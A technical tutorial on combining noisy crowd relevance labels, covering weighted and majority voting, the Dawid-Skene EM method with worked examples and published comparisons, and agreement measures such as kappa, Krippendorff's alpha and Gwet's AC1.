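In a weighted vote, a rater who guesses gets zero weight, and a rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "relevant" label counts as evidence against relevance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) compares the conditions under which the errors of majority and weighted voting vanish as the crowd grows. If the good raters are 90 percent accurate and the rest could be wrong every time, the paper's condition for majority voting requires more than about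 56 percent of the crowd to be good. The weighted vote only needs enough raters whose accuracy differs from one half, in either direction.

If a share $\pi$ of the documents is relevant, the project should add $\log(\pi/(1-\pi))$ to the "relevant" side. At 5 percent prevalence this is −2.94, as if a rater with 95 percent accuracy had voted "not relevant" on every document. A rater may also err more in one direction than the other, in which case the rater's two labels should carry different weights. Suppose a rater accepts 95 percent of the relevant documents and 40 percent of the others. A "relevant" label from this rater multiplies the odds of relevance by only $0.95/0.40$, or about 2.4, but a "not relevant" label divides them by $0.60/0.05$, or 12.

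### Estimating accuracy from the votes alone

Projects rarely know their raters' accuracies. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate them in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), which dealt with clinicians who record different answers for the same patient. It estimates the labels and the raters' accuracies together:

1. Give every document its majority label.
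2. Treat these labels as correct, and count how often each rater gave each label to the relevant documents and to the non-relevant ones. These counts make up the rater's error table. Also count what share of all documents is relevant.
3. Use the error tables to calculate the probability that each document is relevant, given its votes.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the labels, so that a document with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a relevant document and 0.3 of a non-relevant one. Stop when the numbers settle.

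In the notation of *CrowdAgent* (2025), which describes an automated labelling system, $\pi_k(j,c)$ is the probability that rater $k$ gives label $j$ when the true label is $c$. If $\rho_c$ is the share of documents whose true label is $c$, and $l_{ik}$ is rater $k$'s label for document $i$, step 3 calculates

$$P(\text{true label of } i \text{ is } c)\;\propto\;\rho_c\prod_k \pi_k(l_{ik},c).$$

In this example, raters A, B and C label 100 documents, half of them relevant. A is right 90 percent of the time and B and C are each right 60 percent of the time, on both relevant and irrelevant documents, but the people running the project don't know this. If the raters' errors are independent, the votes should look like this.

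| Votes of A, B, C | Documents | Majority label | Probability of relevance after one round | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 12 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 17 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

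The majority labels 50 documents relevant. A agreed on 41 of them, and B and C on 38 each. The counts are the same for the 50 documents the majority labels not relevant, so the estimated accuracies are 0.82 for A and 0.76 for B and C. B and C labelled nine documents relevant that A did not. If such a document is relevant, the probability of these votes is $0.18\times0.76\times0.76=0.104$. If it is not, the probability is $0.82\times0.24\times0.24=0.047$. The document is therefore relevant with probability $0.104/(0.104+0.047)=0.69$, so weighting the raters does not change its label.

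One round changes no labels, because the first error tables overstate the accuracy of B and C, whose votes helped to choose the labels that the tables treat as correct. With more rounds, the probability for these nine documents falls to 0.59, 0.55, 0.52 and 0.50, and in the sixth round it drops below one half. The accuracy estimates settle at the true values, 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B and C. The final labels all match A's and are right on 90 documents, compared with 79 for the majority vote.

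The method can identify A as the most accurate rater without knowing any answers, by using how often the raters agree with each other. If two raters with accuracies $p$ and $q$ err independently, the share of documents on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$. A agrees with B on 58 documents and with C on 58, so B and C are equally accurate. B and C agree with each other on only 52, which gives $(2p-1)^2=0.04$ and an accuracy of 0.6 for each. For A and B, $(2p-1)\times0.2=0.16$, so A's accuracy is 0.9. Two raters provide only one such equation for two unknown accuracies, so a project with just two raters, like the one in the ten-document example, can't use the votes to find out which rater is better.

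### How the estimates go wrong

This calculation gives wrong accuracy estimates if raters share errors. Suppose that B and C still have an accuracy of 0.6 but tend to misjudge the same documents, perhaps because both look for the query's words. They are both right on 50 documents, both wrong on 30, and split on 20. They now agree on 80 documents, while A still agrees with each of them on 58. The method estimates an accuracy of about 0.89 for B and C and 0.60 for A, nearly the reverse of their true accuracies. On the 32 documents where B and C agree with each other against A, the method gives their label a 98 percent probability of being correct, but only 5 of those labels are right. The final labels are 68 percent accurate, the same as a majority vote's.

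If every rater has the same bias, the method cannot detect it. Singer and colleagues studied raters who give positive labels more often to one group of items than to another, and concluded that in small crowds majority voting can accumulate such a bias instead of filtering it out. Suppose raters accept 55 percent of pages from famous websites and 45 percent of equally good pages from obscure ones. If they vote independently within each group, a majority vote of five raters accepts 59 percent and 41 percent, which widens the gap from 10 points to about 19. Estimated weights would not help, because the raters who share the bias most strongly would agree with the others most often and get the largest weights.

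The estimates also depend on the majority being right most of the time. In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) point out that simple models of this kind fit the votes equally well if every label is reversed and every good rater is treated as a bad one. Starting from the majority vote selects the version in which most raters are mostly right. They also warn that such models can underrate people with valid minority views. In a collection with many queries like "dog day afternoon meaning", a rater who tends to think of the idiom when the others think of the film would get a low weight, even on unambiguous documents.

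Even when raters are independent, each must label enough documents for their accuracy to be estimated reliably. In a pool where 31 percent of documents are relevant, a rater who has labelled 20 has seen about six relevant ones. Someone who recognises 80 percent of relevant documents will get all six right about a quarter of the time. The rater's error table then has a zero for missed relevant documents, so a single "not relevant" from this rater rules out relevance whatever the others say. Adding one to each count in the table before dividing prevents this, and changes the estimated share of relevant documents the rater recognises from six out of six to 0.875.

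### Known answers as an anchor

Singer and colleagues note that the best weights require gold-standard labels to estimate each rater's errors, and that projects often have none. But even a few documents with known labels help. An expert can label a random sample, or the project can slip documents with known labels into each rater's work. In step 3 of the method, the project fixes the probabilities for these documents at 0 or 1 and estimates only the rest.

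In the example with shared errors, suppose that an expert labels a random ten of the 100 documents and the project treats those labels as known. The method then estimates an accuracy of about 0.65 for A and 0.85 for B and C, which is still badly wrong because the other 90 documents outweigh the ten. On the ten known documents alone, A would get nine right on average, and B and C six each. Weights based on those results would rank the raters correctly and let A outvote the other two. Projects should therefore calculate each rater's accuracy on the known documents separately and compare it with the method's estimate. A large gap for several raters suggests that they share errors.

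Accuracy scores from small samples are noisy. With 50 known documents, a rater who is truly 60 percent accurate will usually score between 46 and 74 percent, which is precise enough to identify a poor rater but not to rank two good ones. The known documents also need to be as hard as the rest. If a project picks only obvious cases, everyone looks accurate, and the weights come out too large and too similar. Experts make mistakes too, and a wrong known answer lowers the scores of raters who labeled that document correctly.

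### Results on relevance labels

Hosseini and colleagues found that a method of the same kind as Dawid and Skene's was more accurate than majority voting on book search. It also ranked the search systems more accurately on their crowd labels, which came from the 2010 round of INEX, a retrieval evaluation campaign. Its lead was largest when there were few labels of uneven quality, as expected, since a small panel has fewer good raters to outvote a bad one.

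Kutlu and colleagues mixed expert and crowd labels on two TREC collections, and their results show how the gain from weighting raters depends on the crowd. The 2014 collection had 25,099 crowd labels for 5,000 documents, or about five each. The 2009 collection had 20,535, or about six per document, and its workers varied more in reliability. The researchers combined the votes once by majority and once by Dawid and Skene's method, then compared the results with NIST's labels. The shares in the last two columns are calculated from their rounded figures.

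| Collection | Rule | Agreement with NIST | Labelled relevant | NIST's relevant documents accepted | NIST's non-relevant documents rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Majority | 65% | 69% | 81% | 46% |
| 2009 | Dawid-Skene | 70% | 58% | 76% | 63% |
| 2014 | Majority | 80% | 53% | 87% | 75% |
| 2014 | Dawid-Skene | 81% | 48% | 82% | 80% |

NIST labelled 54 percent of the 2009 documents and 45 percent of the 2014 documents relevant. Crowds tend to label more documents relevant than NIST does. The method removed much of that excess, but it also rejected a few more documents that NIST had accepted. It made label quality slightly more even across topics, reducing the standard deviation of agreement across topics from 0.13 to 0.11 for 2009 and from 0.17 to 0.15 for 2014.

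A gain of one point on the 2014 collection is too small to matter for most purposes. It may not even be a gain in accuracy, since NIST's label was wrong in about half the disagreements that two of the researchers inspected. The 2009 gain of five points is more convincing, but 30 percent of the labels still differed from NIST's. Even with weighting, expert assessors had to do more than half the labelling in the 2009 collection before the ranking of systems closely matched NIST's.

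### Newer comparisons

Beskorovainyi (2026) found larger gains in a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*. Simulated raters confirmed or rejected a product category, a task similar to giving a yes-or-no relevance label. Five of the 12 raters were 85 to 97 percent accurate, five were 58 to 72 percent accurate, and two were right half the time or less. Each of 1,500 items received three, five or seven votes.

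| Votes per item | Majority vote | Simple reliability weight | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

The simple weight came from a rule a company had used in production. Every rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for each vote that agrees with the group's decision and loses 0.1 for each that doesn't, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agrees with the group more than half the time gradually rises to the maximum. The median final weight was therefore 2 for both good and mediocre raters, and with three votes per item even the two worst raters ended near 1.9. By the log-odds formula, a rater with accuracy 0.91 should count nearly four times as much as one with accuracy 0.65. Running the rule over the data up to 20 times made almost no difference.

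The simulation suits Dawid and Skene's method well because the simulated raters erred independently and each labelled at least 375 items on average. When Beskorovainyi replaced the two worst raters with mediocre ones, the method's lead over majority voting shrank to 3.0–3.5 points. When the raters missed positive items more often than they wrongly accepted negative ones, the lead grew to 8.7–10.8 points, because the method estimates the two error rates separately, which the other rules can't do.

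Better labels also improved the classifiers trained on them, though the effect was smaller. A classifier based on short strings of letters scored 1.2 to 1.8 points higher when trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's method than on majority-vote labels. A simpler classifier based on whole words gained less than one point.

Results on human votes are more mixed. Wullschleger and colleagues tested several methods on six sets of crowd labels with expert-confirmed answers. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect labels.

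| Labels | Votes per item | Spread of raters' accuracy (standard deviation) | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 4.2 | 24 points | 0.694 | 0.771 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.6 | 17 points | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Photos of similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 15 points | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10 | 12 points | 0.917 | 0.929 |
| Small photos, set N | 3 | 6 points | 0.912 | 0.908 |
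| Small photos, set H | 51 | 6 points | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The method helped most where the raters differed most in accuracy. Where they were about equally accurate, it did not help, and on set N it did slightly but significantly worse than the majority vote. The gain on the sentence task could be due to chance. Six datasets are too few to prove the pattern, and part of the measured spread in accuracy comes from raters who labelled only a few items. But the pattern agrees with Kutlu and colleagues' results and with the log-odds formula, which gives equal weights to equally accurate raters.

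On the music labels, weighting raters helped, but estimating too many numbers for each rater hurt accuracy. With ten genres, an error table needs 90 separate numbers per rater, and the raters had labelled 67 clips on average. A simpler method that weights people by how often they agree with the current consensus scored 0.796, against 0.771 for Dawid and Skene's method. The simpler method did worse than Dawid and Skene's on the film reviews and the animal photos, which had more labels per rater. Models that also estimate how hard each item is were the most stable overall and had the best score on four of the six datasets, though by small margins.

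de-Marcos and colleagues chose a plain majority vote for their eleven language models partly because earlier studies had found that it beats Dawid and Skene's method with 10 to 20 fairly good raters. They did not test this themselves. It is plausible, because a majority of eleven independent raters who are each 80 percent accurate is already right about 99 percent of the time, and a more complicated method can hardly improve on that but can still overfit. The argument doesn't carry over to three crowd workers of mixed quality, or to eleven raters who share errors.

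### Graded scales

Dawid and Skene's method treats the grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 as unrelated categories, so its error table needs 12 numbers per rater, compared with two for a yes-or-no label. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, argues that this wastes data, because a rater who gives a document a 3 has also implied that it deserves more than a 1. Ahn's alternative estimates four numbers per rater on the same scale. One measures how well the rater tells good items from bad ones, and the other three are thresholds for how readily the rater moves up to each higher grade. The thresholds also correct for generous and strict raters, like the four in *NormasTCU* who used the grades in different proportions.

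Ahn proved that on a scale with three to ten grades, Dawid and Skene's method almost always needs more data than the other method to reach the same accuracy, even when its assumptions hold. With two grades, both methods do equally well, so switching would not help a project with yes-or-no labels.

To test the argument, Ahn drew random panels of five language models that had rated summaries, chatbot replies and translations. Ahn then measured how closely the combined ratings followed human ones, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

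| Ratings | Items | Plain mean | Mean without the least-agreeing rater | Dawid-Skene | Ahn's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 50 | 0.518 | 0.538 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Summaries | 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Chatbot replies | 50 | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
| Chatbot replies | 360 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations | 50 | 0.441 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
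| Translations | 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than the plain mean on all three tasks, but with the full sets it did better. Dropping the rater who agreed least with the others beat the plain mean in every row, and at 50 items it also always beat Dawid and Skene's method. All the differences between methods are small, and the raters were language models, which may differ from one another in other ways than people do. Before dropping the human rater who agrees least with the others, a project should check that this person is careless and not reading the queries in another valid way.

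### When the extra work pays

Estimated weights are most useful when a project has three to seven votes per document, raters who clearly differ in quality, and at least a few hundred labels from most of them. Crowd workers on yes-or-no relevance labels often fit this description. If the raters are a small, trained team of similar ability, or if each document has ten or more good votes, a majority vote will give nearly the same labels and is easier to explain. On a graded scale with a few dozen documents, taking the median or mean is safer than estimating an error table for every rater.

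The software is free and takes minutes to run, so most of the work is checking the result. A project can calculate the labels with and without the weights and list the documents on which they differ. In the 100-document example there are 18, and an expert who read them would find A right on about 14, which is good evidence for the weights. If B and C shared errors, the two sets of labels would be identical, so the expert should also read some documents on which the weighted label differs from that of a rater who did well on the known answers.

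## Measuring agreement with kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Before weighting raters by their estimated accuracy, most project teams want a single number for how consistent the labels are. The easiest measure to calculate is percent agreement, the share of rater pairs that gave the same label to the same item. Raters A and B from the ten-document example agreed on eight documents, so their percent agreement is 80 percent.

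Two people who never read the documents would also agree on some of them. If A and B had each assigned four "relevant" and six "not relevant" labels at random, both would have chosen "relevant" on $0.4\times0.4=16$ percent of documents on average and "not relevant" on $0.6\times0.6=36$ percent, for a total agreement of 52 percent. Their actual agreement of 80 percent is 28 points above chance, out of a possible 48. Agreement coefficients such as kappa and alpha are ratios of this kind. They are negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

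In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, a survey of how researchers build text datasets, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) note that percent agreement depends on the number of categories. Two raters who guess at random, choosing each label equally often, agree half the time on a yes-or-no label but only a quarter of the time on four grades. They discourage using percent agreement and say it should never be the only measure reported.

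Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, had ten crowd workers judge whether each of 96 videos was authentic or manipulated. On the first set of 48 videos, pairs of workers agreed 57.5 percent of the time. The workers called about 60 percent of these videos authentic, so chance alone would give about 52 percent agreement, and alpha was only 0.113. On the second set, pairs agreed 67.7 percent of the time and alpha was 0.353. The average share of workers in the majority was 69.6 percent for the first set, but ten people tossing coins would average 62 percent.

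### How kappa and pi calculate chance

Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi, both for two raters, share one formula,

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they calculate $p_e$. Kappa uses each rater's own proportions, multiplying A's share of "relevant" labels by B's, doing the same for "not relevant", and adding the two. Pi pools the labels of both raters and squares the share of each label. A and B both labelled four documents relevant, so the two methods give the same result, $(0.80-0.52)/(1-0.52)=0.583$.

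Kappa and pi differ when one rater labels more documents relevant than the other. Suppose two pairs of raters each label 100 documents, and each pair agrees that 30 are relevant and 40 are not. In the first pair, each rater accepts 15 of the 30 disputed documents, so each labels 45 documents relevant. In the second pair, one rater accepts all 30, so that rater labels 60 documents relevant and the other labels 30. Pi is 0.39 for both pairs. Kappa is 0.39 for the first pair but 0.44 for the second, because raters who accept different numbers of documents would agree less often by chance.

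Kappa is therefore higher for the pair in which one rater is twice as generous as the other. This is usually a drawback for relevance labels, because the people collecting them want to detect such differences, like the one between the students and the topic writers in Sakai and colleagues' collection.

Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. If an item has $m$ labels and $n_j$ of them are label $j$, the agreement on that item is the share of its rater pairs that match,

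$$P=\frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j-1)}{m(m-1)}.$$

Fleiss' kappa scores each item by the share of rater pairs that agree, so a 2–1 vote among three raters scores one third. The observed agreement is the average of these scores over all items, and the chance agreement comes from the pooled label shares, as in Scott's pi. Klie and colleagues point out that Fleiss' kappa therefore extends Scott's pi and not Cohen's kappa, despite its name. They also note that it assumes raters are chosen at random for each item. This suits crowd work better than a small team whose members all label everything.

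### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Klaus Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from the study of texts and media, starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ in the ten-document example is 0.2, because A and B split on two documents out of ten. To find the expected disagreement $D_e$, imagine writing each of the 20 labels on a slip of paper and putting all the slips in a bag. Eight say "relevant" and twelve say "not relevant". Two slips drawn one after the other, without returning the first, will differ with probability

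$$D_e=\frac{2\times8\times12}{20\times19}=0.505,$$

so alpha is $1-0.2/0.505=0.604$.

Pi corresponds to returning the first slip before drawing the second. The expected disagreement is then $2\times8\times12/(20\times20)=0.48$, which gives 0.583 as before. For two raters and unordered labels, alpha is therefore pi with a correction for small samples. With $n$ labels in total,

$$\alpha=\pi+\frac{1-\pi}{n}.$$

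The correction adds 0.02 with 20 labels and 0.002 with 200. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa are related in the same way when every item has the same number of labels.

Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even when two raters label everything with unordered categories. For the second pair of raters above, kappa is 0.44 and alpha is 0.40, and labelling more documents in the same proportions would not close the gap. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures for language research, James (2026) wrongly states that the two are equivalent in this case. The guide is more useful on the kinds of data each coefficient accepts, which the table below summarises. The last row, AC1, is explained below.

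| Coefficient | Raters | Source of chance agreement | Missing labels | Graded labels | Ten-document example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater's own proportions | No | Weighted version | 0.583 |
| Scott's pi | Two | Pooled proportions | No | No | 0.583 |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same number for every item | Pooled proportions | No | No | 0.583 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Pooled labels, drawn without replacement | Yes | Yes | 0.604 |
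| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Pooled proportions, in a different formula | Yes | Related version, AC2 | 0.615 |

### When relevant documents are rare

Suppose A and B had instead agreed that eight documents were not relevant and split on the other two. Their percent agreement would still be 80 percent. But only two of the 20 labels would be "relevant", so the expected disagreement would be $2\times2\times18/(20\times19)=0.189$ and alpha would be $1-0.2/0.189=-0.06$.

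This is because dealing the 20 labels out at random, two to a document, would usually produce the same result. The two "relevant" labels would land on the same document one time in 19. The rest of the time they would land on different documents and produce two splits, as A and B did. A and B agreed only on documents that both marked not relevant, so their labels give no evidence that they can recognise a relevant one.

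The first-pass annotators in Cecil and Freedman's experiment, who looked for errors in chatbot answers, agreed on about 85 percent of sections but had an alpha of only 0.15. Both figures make sense if about one label in ten was "error", because two people who each flagged a random tenth of the sections would disagree on about 18 percent of them, only slightly more than the annotators' 15 percent. The experiment's medical experts agreed on 81 percent of sections with an alpha of 0.05, which would make sense if about nine labels in ten were "error".

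Alpha also falls for competent raters when relevant documents become rarer. Suppose that two raters are each right on 90 percent of relevant documents and 90 percent of the others, and that their errors are independent. They agree on 82 percent of documents in any collection, but the coefficients change:

| Share of documents truly relevant | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
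| 31% | 82% | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

This fall reflects a real change in the labels, though some researchers call it a paradox or a flaw in the coefficient. At 5 percent prevalence, as in the earlier example of 1,000 items, most of a single rater's "relevant" labels are mistakes, and two raters seldom mislabel the same document. But alpha can't be used to compare raters across collections with different prevalence. A team that scores 0.60 on a pool of highly ranked documents and 0.25 on a random sample may have worked equally well on both.

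### Gwet's AC1 and the objections to it

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2001 as a more stable coefficient for lopsided labels. It uses the same formula as kappa, but for two labels its chance agreement is

$$p_e=2\pi_1(1-\pi_1),$$

where $\pi_1$ is the pooled share of "relevant" labels. With $K$ categories, $p_e$ is the sum of $\pi_j(1-\pi_j)$ over the categories, divided by $K-1$. The reasoning is that raters guess only on some items, and that labels concentrated on one category are a sign that they seldom guessed. In the example with two splits and no agreed relevant document, the share of "relevant" labels is 0.1, so $p_e$ is 0.18 and AC1 is $(0.80-0.18)/(1-0.18)=0.76$.

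*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports AC1 beside alpha for this reason. Its 22 annotators checked whether a language model had correctly filled in 30 facts, such as the licence or publisher, about each of 102 datasets. They rated 83.4 percent of the entries "correct" on a three-level scale. With labels this lopsided, chance agreement is about 70 to 72 percent with pi's formula and 14 or 15 percent with AC1's.

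The first objection to AC1 is that it can be well above zero for raters who ignore the documents. Two people who each mark a random tenth of the documents relevant will agree on about 82 percent of them. Their AC1 is about 0.78, higher than that of many careful teams, while their alpha is about 0. In the table above, AC1 also rises as relevant documents become rarer, although the raters stay the same and their "relevant" labels become less trustworthy.

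AC1 also changes when the scale includes categories that nobody used. If the ten documents had been labelled on a four-grade scale and the raters had used only two of the grades, AC1 would be 0.76 instead of 0.62. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, an older coefficient that James describes, has the same weakness because it assumes that all categories are equally likely. It would rise from 0.60 to 0.73. Alpha, pi and kappa would stay the same.

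A project can get round the problem by calculating agreement separately for each label. For two raters, the agreement on "relevant" is

$$\frac{2a}{2a+s},$$

where $a$ is the number of documents that both call relevant and $s$ is the number of splits. This is the chance that a document will get a second "relevant" label if it has one already. It is also the F1 score of one rater's "relevant" labels measured against the other's. In the original ten-document example, agreement is $6/8=75$ percent on "relevant" and $10/12=83$ percent on "not relevant". In the lopsided version it is 0 and 89 percent, which shows at once where the 80 percent came from.

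For relevance labels, where the rare label is usually the one that matters, alpha and these two percentages are more informative than AC1. Reporting AC1 beside them does little harm, but AC1 alone can be high even when raters never agree that a document is relevant.

### Distance functions for graded labels

On a graded scale, a disagreement between 0 and 2 is more serious than one between 0 and 1. Alpha can account for this with a distance function, which assigns a number to each possible pair of labels. $D_o$ is the average distance between two labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the bag. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For numerical grades, it is usually the squared difference.

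Suppose two raters grade ten documents from 0 to 2. They both give a 0 to five documents, a 1 to one document and a 2 to two documents, and they split 0–1 on one document and 1–2 on another. The bag contains eleven 0s, four 1s and five 2s. With unordered labels, the expected disagreement is

$$\frac{2(11\times4+11\times5+4\times5)}{20\times19}=0.626,$$

and alpha is $1-0.2/0.626=0.68$. With squared differences, each of the 55 possible pairs of a 0 and a 2 counts four times, so the expected disagreement is 1.495. The observed disagreement is still 0.2, because both splits are one grade apart, and alpha is 0.87.

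If both splits are between 0 and 2 instead, the ranking of the two methods reverses:

| Splits | Unordered labels | Ordinal distance | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0–1 and one 1–2 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Two 0–2 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The ordinal distance assumes only that the grades have an order. It counts the pooled labels that lie between two grades, plus half the labels at each of those two grades, and squares the total. In this example it gives almost the same values as the squared difference. It is the safer choice when the steps between grades mean different things, as they do on NIST's passage scale.

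If a project will later reduce the grades to relevant and not relevant, it should also calculate alpha on the reduced labels. In the first case above, alpha is 0.81 if grades 1 and 2 both count as relevant, and 0.75 if only grade 2 does. Agreement on each grade shows which one the raters apply least consistently. It is 91 percent for grade 0, 80 percent for grade 2 and 50 percent for grade 1.

Correlation is a poor substitute for agreement on graded labels, as James warns and Klie and colleagues also warn. Suppose one rater gives four documents the grades 0, 0, 1 and 2, and another gives them 1, 1, 2 and 3. The correlation is perfect, but the raters never agree, and alpha with squared differences is 0.53. The constant gap matters if grade 1 is the cutoff for relevance, but not if the labels are only used to rank the documents.

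Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) show in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* that a distance function can extend alpha to translations, ranked lists and boxes drawn on images. A search project could use one to compare the sentences that raters, like Kutlu and colleagues' crowd workers, copy out to justify their labels. But Braylan and colleagues found that the acceptable value of alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function. The same ratings can have an alpha of 0.87 with squared differences and 0.68 with unordered labels, so the higher value does not mean that the raters agreed more.

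They also note that people use "Krippendorff's alpha" both for the general formula and for one particular distance. A report should therefore name the distance, and the project should choose it before seeing the results. The general formula also has variants. Braylan and colleagues calculate $D_e$ only from pairs of labels on different items, which gives 0.617 instead of 0.604 in the ten-document example. The difference disappears in larger collections.

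Graded scores that bunch together can lower alpha, just as a rare label can. Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset*, had two annotators score the output of three language models on a scale from 0 to 10. The mean difference between the two annotators' scores, averaged over the three models, was 0.84 points, and 73 percent of the pairs were within one point. Yet alpha with squared differences averaged 0.157 over six aspects of quality, while AC2, the graded version of AC1, averaged 0.764.

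The annotators' scores for the coherence of the models' reasoning differed by only 0.46 points on average, but alpha was −0.043 because two scores for the same fact-check were about as far apart as two scores for different ones. Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to the narrow range of scores, not to serious disagreement. They are probably right that the disagreements were small, but the scores still can't show which fact-checks had the more coherent reasoning. Averaging over the models also removed any differences between models, and the annotators may have agreed better on those.

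### Missing labels

In most large projects, some raters label only part of the collection. Alpha uses every item with at least two labels and ignores the rest. In the example below, three raters label six documents, and some labels are missing.

| Document | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | – | 0 | – |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

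Document 4 drops out because there is no second label to compare. The other five documents have 12 labels, five of them "relevant". The disagreement on a document is the share of its rater pairs that differ, which is 1 for document 2, two thirds for document 6 and 0 for the others. Each document counts in proportion to its number of labels, so

$$D_o=\frac{2\times1+3\times\tfrac23}{12}=0.333,\qquad D_e=\frac{2\times5\times7}{12\times11}=0.530,$$

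and alpha is 0.37. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every document, so with three raters it could use only documents 3 and 6.

This works well if the gaps are unrelated to the documents, for instance because each rater received a random share. If raters skip the documents they find hard, agreement on the remaining labels will be misleadingly high. A project should therefore report how often raters chose an option such as "unable to judge", and check whether they chose it more often for some queries than for others.

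Tie-break votes can inflate alpha. Suppose an expert reads documents 3 and 9 in the ten-document example and the project counts those two votes as a third rater's labels. Alpha rises from 0.604 to 0.64, although A and B disagree as much as before. On a yes-or-no label, a third vote on a split item has to match one of the first two, so it always adds an agreeing pair. Alpha should include only votes that the project would have collected regardless of the other raters' labels.

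### Agreement on engineering documents

In *BLUEPRINT*, Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues (2026) built a search system for old engineering drawings and procedures at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. To test it, one expert and two trained raters graded the top results of several systems for 50 queries on a scale from 0 to 2. The researchers report both plain kappa and weighted kappa, which penalises larger gaps between raters' grades more heavily.

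| Raters | Items | Percent agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 324 | 72.8% | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 1 and 3 | 300 | 76.7% | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 2 and 3 | 324 | 77.2% | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Raters 2 and 3 agreed slightly more often than raters 1 and 3, but their kappa was much lower. The agreement rates and kappas imply chance agreement of about 64 percent for raters 2 and 3 and 52 percent for raters 1 and 3, so raters 2 and 3 evidently gave more of their labels to one grade. Seefried and colleagues identify the raters only by number, so it is unclear whether the trained raters agreed with the expert as closely as they agreed with each other.

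All three raters graded 290 items and gave the same grade on 63.8 percent of them, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40. The overlaps in the table imply that another 78 items had grades from only two raters. Fleiss' kappa leaves those out, but alpha could have used them. On the 290 items, alpha's small-sample correction is negligible, so alpha for unordered grades would also be 0.40. Weighted kappa is 0.13 to 0.18 higher than plain kappa for each pair of raters, which suggests that many disagreements were by only one grade.

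The researchers call this agreement "strong" in the main text and "moderate" in the appendix. Which word fits depends on the cut-offs a reader accepts. The next section covers the usual ones, such as 0.667 and 0.8.

The raters agreed less about the results of BLUEPRINT, the system the study set out to evaluate, than about those of most other systems (0.42 to 0.63, against typically 0.74 to 0.89). Seefried and colleagues attribute this to their system finding more borderline documents, which is plausible and fits the effect of a lopsided scale. The weakest system put a relevant document first for only 18 percent of queries, against 74 percent for BLUEPRINT, and raters easily agree that an obviously wrong result is a 0.

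### What to calculate and report

A project should calculate agreement from the raters' original, independent labels, never from adjudicated ones. Comparing a rater with the final reference labels is also misleading, because that rater's votes helped decide those labels. In the ten-document example, the expert sided with A on both disputed documents, so A matches the reference on all ten, but this is not evidence that A is a perfect rater.

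For most relevance projects, alpha is the best main coefficient because it accepts any number of raters, missing ratings and graded scales. Percent agreement and the share of each label should appear with it, so that readers can see whether a low alpha comes from frequent disagreement, as with the workers who judged videos, or from a rare label, as with the annotators who looked for errors. Reporting agreement on each label or grade takes one more line.

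A confidence interval shows how much alpha depends on which documents were sampled, and it is usually calculated with the bootstrap. The project draws documents at random from its sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has as many as it started with. It calculates alpha on this new sample, repeats the process at least a thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

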